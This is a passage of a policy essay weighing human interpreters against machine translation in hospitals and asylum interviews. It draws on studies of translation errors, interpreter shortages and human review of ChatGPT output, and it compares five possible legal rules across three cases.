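The best argument for requiring human interpreters is that software performs badly in some languages, such as Somali in the Seattle hospital study and Tigrinya in the Belgian tests of March 2026. But software came close to the professional standard in Spanish, so the same evidence supports a narrower rule. A government could require human interpreters only for languages in which software has failed a recent test. It would have to repeat the tests often, because Tigrinya scores are already rising and some companies' scores in other languages have fallen.

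Interpreters can also ask what someone meant. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, imagines a patient who describes chest tightness with an idiom. The software translates it as "discomfort" rather than "pressure", and the doctor puts off further tests. A trained interpreter would have asked the patient to explain. Lopez Vera adds that software presents its output with the same apparent confidence whether or not it is right. Some systems have internal uncertainty signals, but in experiments these flagged few of the errors.

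In an asylum interview, the rules limit how far an interpreter can help. In Britain, an interpreter may ask permission to clarify an answer and may step in over a misunderstanding. Otherwise they must stay silent, even if they suspect that one side has missed the point of a question. Good gives the example of officials who, before Romania joined the EU, asked Romanian applicants whether they had tried moving elsewhere in the country. The applicants said only that it was impossible. They didn't know that the reason mattered legally, so they left out that moving required a permit from the police they were fleeing. An interpreter who supplied this fact would risk a rebuke for giving evidence.

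Another argument for requiring human interpreters is that they can be held accountable, because they give their name and signature and are bound by a professional code. But according to Good, people rarely challenge the interpreting during a British hearing, because hardly anyone else in the room knows both languages, and complaints made afterwards usually fail. The audio recording that EU law now requires would probably protect an applicant more than an interpreter's signature, and it would work just as well for checking translation software.

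The evidence that human interpreters improve informed consent is fairly good. After one hospital put interpreter phones at the bedside, the share of patients who gave adequate informed consent nearly doubled. Nobody has run the same test with software. Lopez Vera raises a second consent issue, that patients may not know an app is sending their medical details to another company.

Lopez Vera's broadest worry is that routine use of AI would normalise a lower standard of care for people who don't speak English. But the present standard is already low, since many of them get discharge instructions only in English. She does accept AI as a supplement when no professional interpreter is available.

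### Arguments against a requirement

A legal requirement to use human interpreters is hard to meet where there are too few of them. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago and has about five million people, employs fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. Low pay, stress and the psychological toll of the work make it hard to recruit and keep them. A court there that insists on an interpreter may have to postpone the hearing, which keeps a jailed defendant in jail longer.

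Interpreter shortages are partly a result of what institutions are willing to pay, so they are a better argument for phasing in a requirement than for abandoning it. A requirement could raise pay and draw people into the profession, while unrestricted use of machine translation would probably do the opposite. Phone and video services also let one interpreter serve many hospitals, which works well when a hospital needs a Spanish interpreter overnight.

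Remote services help less with rare languages. A hospital may have to use relay interpreting, in which one interpreter translates from the patient's language into, say, Amharic, and another from Amharic into English. The Section 1557 regulation allows this, but it takes more time and adds a second chance of error. If each interpreter conveys 95% of statements correctly and their errors are independent, about 90% of statements will be correct after both steps (0.95² ≈ 0.90).

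Cost is a weaker objection to requiring human interpreters for conversations, since phone interpreters charge little for a short consultation. It matters more for written translation and for languages with few interpreters or translators.

Privacy is a reason both for and against requiring human interpreters. The HHS Office for Civil Rights advises hospitals to look for a different interpreter if the patient and the interpreter know each other. In a town with a few dozen Tigrinya-speaking families, the patient may know every local interpreter. With an app, the patient doesn't have to tell a neighbour about a pregnancy, but the app may store the conversation on a company's servers. Using a phone interpreter in another city avoids the need to confide in a neighbour and reduces the risk that the conversation will be stored.

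The remaining objection is that without a machine, patients will rely on relatives or get no help. US law restricts the use of relatives. A hospital may use a child to interpret only in an emergency, and only until a qualified interpreter arrives. Outside emergencies, it may use an untrained adult only if the patient asks in private, with a qualified interpreter present to confirm the request. These limits are sensible, because ad hoc interpreters make more serious errors than professionals. But the limits also mean that a hospital with no interpreter and no machine can't lawfully use the patient's daughter to interpret an ordinary consultation.

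### How reliable asylum interpreters are

The case for requiring human interpreters depends on their accuracy. The anthropologist Good, who has watched many British asylum appeals, describes how even competent interpreters can make a truthful applicant look like a liar.

A British asylum case that reaches appeal normally involves at least three interpreters, one each at the screening interview, the main interview and in court. Others may help to take witness statements or interpret at medical examinations, often bringing the total to five or more. If a word has no exact English equivalent, each interpreter may translate it differently, and the Home Office's representative may then present the difference as a contradiction.

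| What the applicant means | One valid translation | Another valid translation |
|---|---|---|
| Avani, a Tamil month from mid-August to mid-September | August | September |
| A mother's sister's son, in Tamil | Brother | Cousin |
| *Kal*, in everyday Tamil | Foot | Leg |
| Arrest by a militarised police force | Arrest by the police | Arrest by the army |

In one hearing, a Tamil man gave his date of arrival in Colombo as 21 September, then 21 August, then September again. His interview record had August. Good thinks the man may have meant Avani, a Tamil month that runs from mid-August to mid-September, each time, and that the interpreters had translated it sometimes as August and sometimes as September. Neither the man's lawyers nor the judge explained this to the court, although one of the lawyers spoke Tamil.

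Suppose five interpreters each translate the month "Avani", and each has an 80% chance of choosing "August". All five would choose the same month only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33). Better interpreters would not solve this problem. An interpreter could leave "Avani" in the English and explain it, and so could a translation program if its developers had set it up to do so.

Other errors come from working conditions. Interpreters in British asylum hearings do not get the case documents, so they have to guess at unfamiliar names and technical terms. They may work for hours without a break, switching between translating each answer after the speaker stops and whispering a translation while others talk. To check that the interpreter and the applicant understand each other, the judge has the applicant tell the interpreter how they travelled to court. This is a very basic test,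 since the interpreter may then have to translate an explanation of Marxist ideology. Interpreters of 41 common languages must meet stricter qualification requirements than interpreters of rarer ones, so the requirements are lowest for some of the languages that software also handles badly.

Interpreters also distort what people say to protect themselves or others. One told Good about "brushing up" applicants' speech to avoid being blamed for bad grammar, then realised that the applicant might sound quite different at the appeal. In Austrian interviews that Pöllabauer studied, an interpreter softened an official's suspicion that an applicant had been memorising an invented story. Another applicant's irritated "I tell you I don't know the name of the river!" became "I don't know the name." Some interpreters hide their difficulty with a dialect for fear of looking incompetent, so officials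 can't always count on a human interpreter to say when they are unsure either.

Even an accurate interpreter changes how applicants tell their story. Officials ask for short answers so that the interpreter can keep up, and an interpreter told Good that people lose track and say less than they intended. Software that translates continuous speech could let applicants talk at length, which is an advantage if the translation is good enough.

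Good draws on observed hearings, interviews and other people's studies, and doesn't give an error rate. Many of his examples are Tamil because he could follow the language himself, and some concern events in the 1990s. They show that a human interpreter doesn't guarantee a fair record, but not that a machine would produce a better one. The software's errors in Somali and Tigrinya are far more serious than a choice between two valid words.

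### Letting a person check the machine

Human review of machine translation is the obvious compromise, and US health law already relies on it. The main test, *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, used 20 real discharge instructions, averaging 75 words, that doctors at Boston Children's Hospital wrote in 2023. The researchers produced three translations of each instruction in each of six languages: one by ChatGPT-4o in December 2024, the same translation corrected by a professional translator, and one written from scratch by another professional.

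Twelve linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced. The corrected ChatGPT translations did as well as or better than the professional ones on overall quality in every language. In Armenian, ChatGPT alone scored 2.4, the professional translation 3.6 and the corrected version 3.9. Raters preferred the corrected version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%.

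Correcting also took less than half the time on average, but the saving varied greatly:

| Language | Minutes to correct | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| All six | 7.1 | 16.8 |

At these average speeds, a translator could finish about eight texts an hour instead of between three and four, which would help with a shortage of translators. The times leave out queues and administration, so a family might wait just as long for a translation if nobody is on duty to check the machine's version.

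The Somali figures may be unreliable. ChatGPT's Somali translations were among its worst, yet the corrector spent less than half as long on each text as the Spanish corrector, whose texts needed much less work. Somali was also the only language in which the corrected version scored below the professional one on adequacy and fluency. The Somali corrector may have left too many errors in, or correctors may work at different speeds. The adequacy and fluency scores also came from only two linguists per language.

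The study reports average ratings, not how many dangerous errors the correctors caught or missed. In Seattle, the machine's Somali sheets averaged about four bad sections each. If a reviewer had a 90% chance of fixing each bad section, independently of the others, about a third of the sheets would still contain at least one (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). In Spanish, where 24% of the sheets had a bad section, usually only one, the same reviewer would leave errors in about 3% of sheets. Review therefore works best where the machine already does well. For Somali, a hospital should probably have a person translate from scratch until someone has counted the errors that reviewers miss.

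Human review of machine translation is much less useful for speech than for written text. A reviewer who checks every sentence before the patient hears it is doing an interpreter's job. Checking a recording afterwards can correct the record, but not the decisions already made.

### Five rules applied to three cases

The table compares five possible rules in three cases: a Spanish discharge sheet, an asylum interview in Tigrinya, and an emergency at night with a patient who speaks a rare language.

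| Rule | Spanish sheet | Tigrinya interview | Night emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a human | Good, but may come too late | Good, after a wait | Bad: no communication until someone is found |
| Machine, with human review | Good if a reviewer is on duty | Bad: review comes after the questions | Bad if treatment waits for the review |
| Human on request | Bad if the patient can't see a reason to ask | Bad if the applicant is afraid to ask | Bad if the patient can't ask |
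| Machine only if no human is available in time | Fair | Good if officials must wait, bad if they can set a short deadline | Good |
| Institution's free choice | Fair, but often unchecked | Bad | Usually good |

Requiring a human interpreter in every case fails most clearly in emergencies. If a patient can't breathe, even a poor machine translation of "Are you allergic to penicillin?" is better than waiting half an hour for an interpreter. The rule also does some harm when a family needs a sheet translated into Spanish, because a family that leaves before the translation is ready goes home with the English version.

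Requiring a person to review machine translations is the best rule for written information sheets, but it doesn't work for asylum interviews. If the software turns "I" into "we", the officer will ask about companions who don't exist, and the applicant's puzzled answers will go into the record. A reviewer who listens to the recording a week later can find the error but can't recover the questions the officer would otherwise have asked. The Belgian reception-centre tool's designers limited it to one-way notices, which a person could check before they were sent.

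A right to a human interpreter on request respects people's preferences, and many of the surgical patients in the Boston study wanted to choose for themselves. British asylum interviews already work roughly this way, since the Home Office provides an interpreter if the applicant asks for one. The rule works when the alternative is speaking English, because applicants know how well they speak it, but it works badly when the alternative is a machine whose errors they can't see. Applicants may also accept the machine to avoid annoying the officer who will decide their claim.

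Letting an institution choose whether to use a human interpreter gives acceptable results when its interests match the patient's, as they mostly do in an emergency. Their interests diverge when the institution saves the interpreter's fee and someone else bears the harm. In the Tigrinya interview, an authority short of interpreters could use the software and treat contradictions caused by translation errors as the applicant's own.

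Allowing a machine only when no interpreter is available in time does best across the three cases, but everything depends on what "in time" means. Waiting for an interpreter is worthwhile when

(chance of serious error with machine − chance with interpreter) × harm from the error > harm from waiting

Suppose that in the emergency, using the machine carries a 10% risk of serious injury and using an interpreter carries a 2% risk, but waiting for the interpreter carries a 20% risk of the same injury. The staff should start with the machine and keep calling interpreters while they use it. In the asylum case, suppose the machine raises the chance of a wrongful refusal by ten percentage points and an interpreter is a month away. Waiting is right unless a month's delay is at least a tenth as bad as a wrongful refusal. The delay would rarely be that bad for someone living with relatives, but it might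 be for someone in detention, who should therefore have a say in whether to wait. Officials could also release a detained applicant until the interpreter is available.

The fallback rule also gives institutions a way to avoid interpreters. A hospital that never signed a contract with a phone interpreting service can truthfully report that no interpreter was available at three in the morning, and an asylum office can schedule interviews too soon for anyone to find one. To prevent this, a regulator could require hospitals to arrange phone interpreting in advance and log their attempts to reach an interpreter. It could also bar asylum offices from citing their own schedules as a reason to use machine translation.
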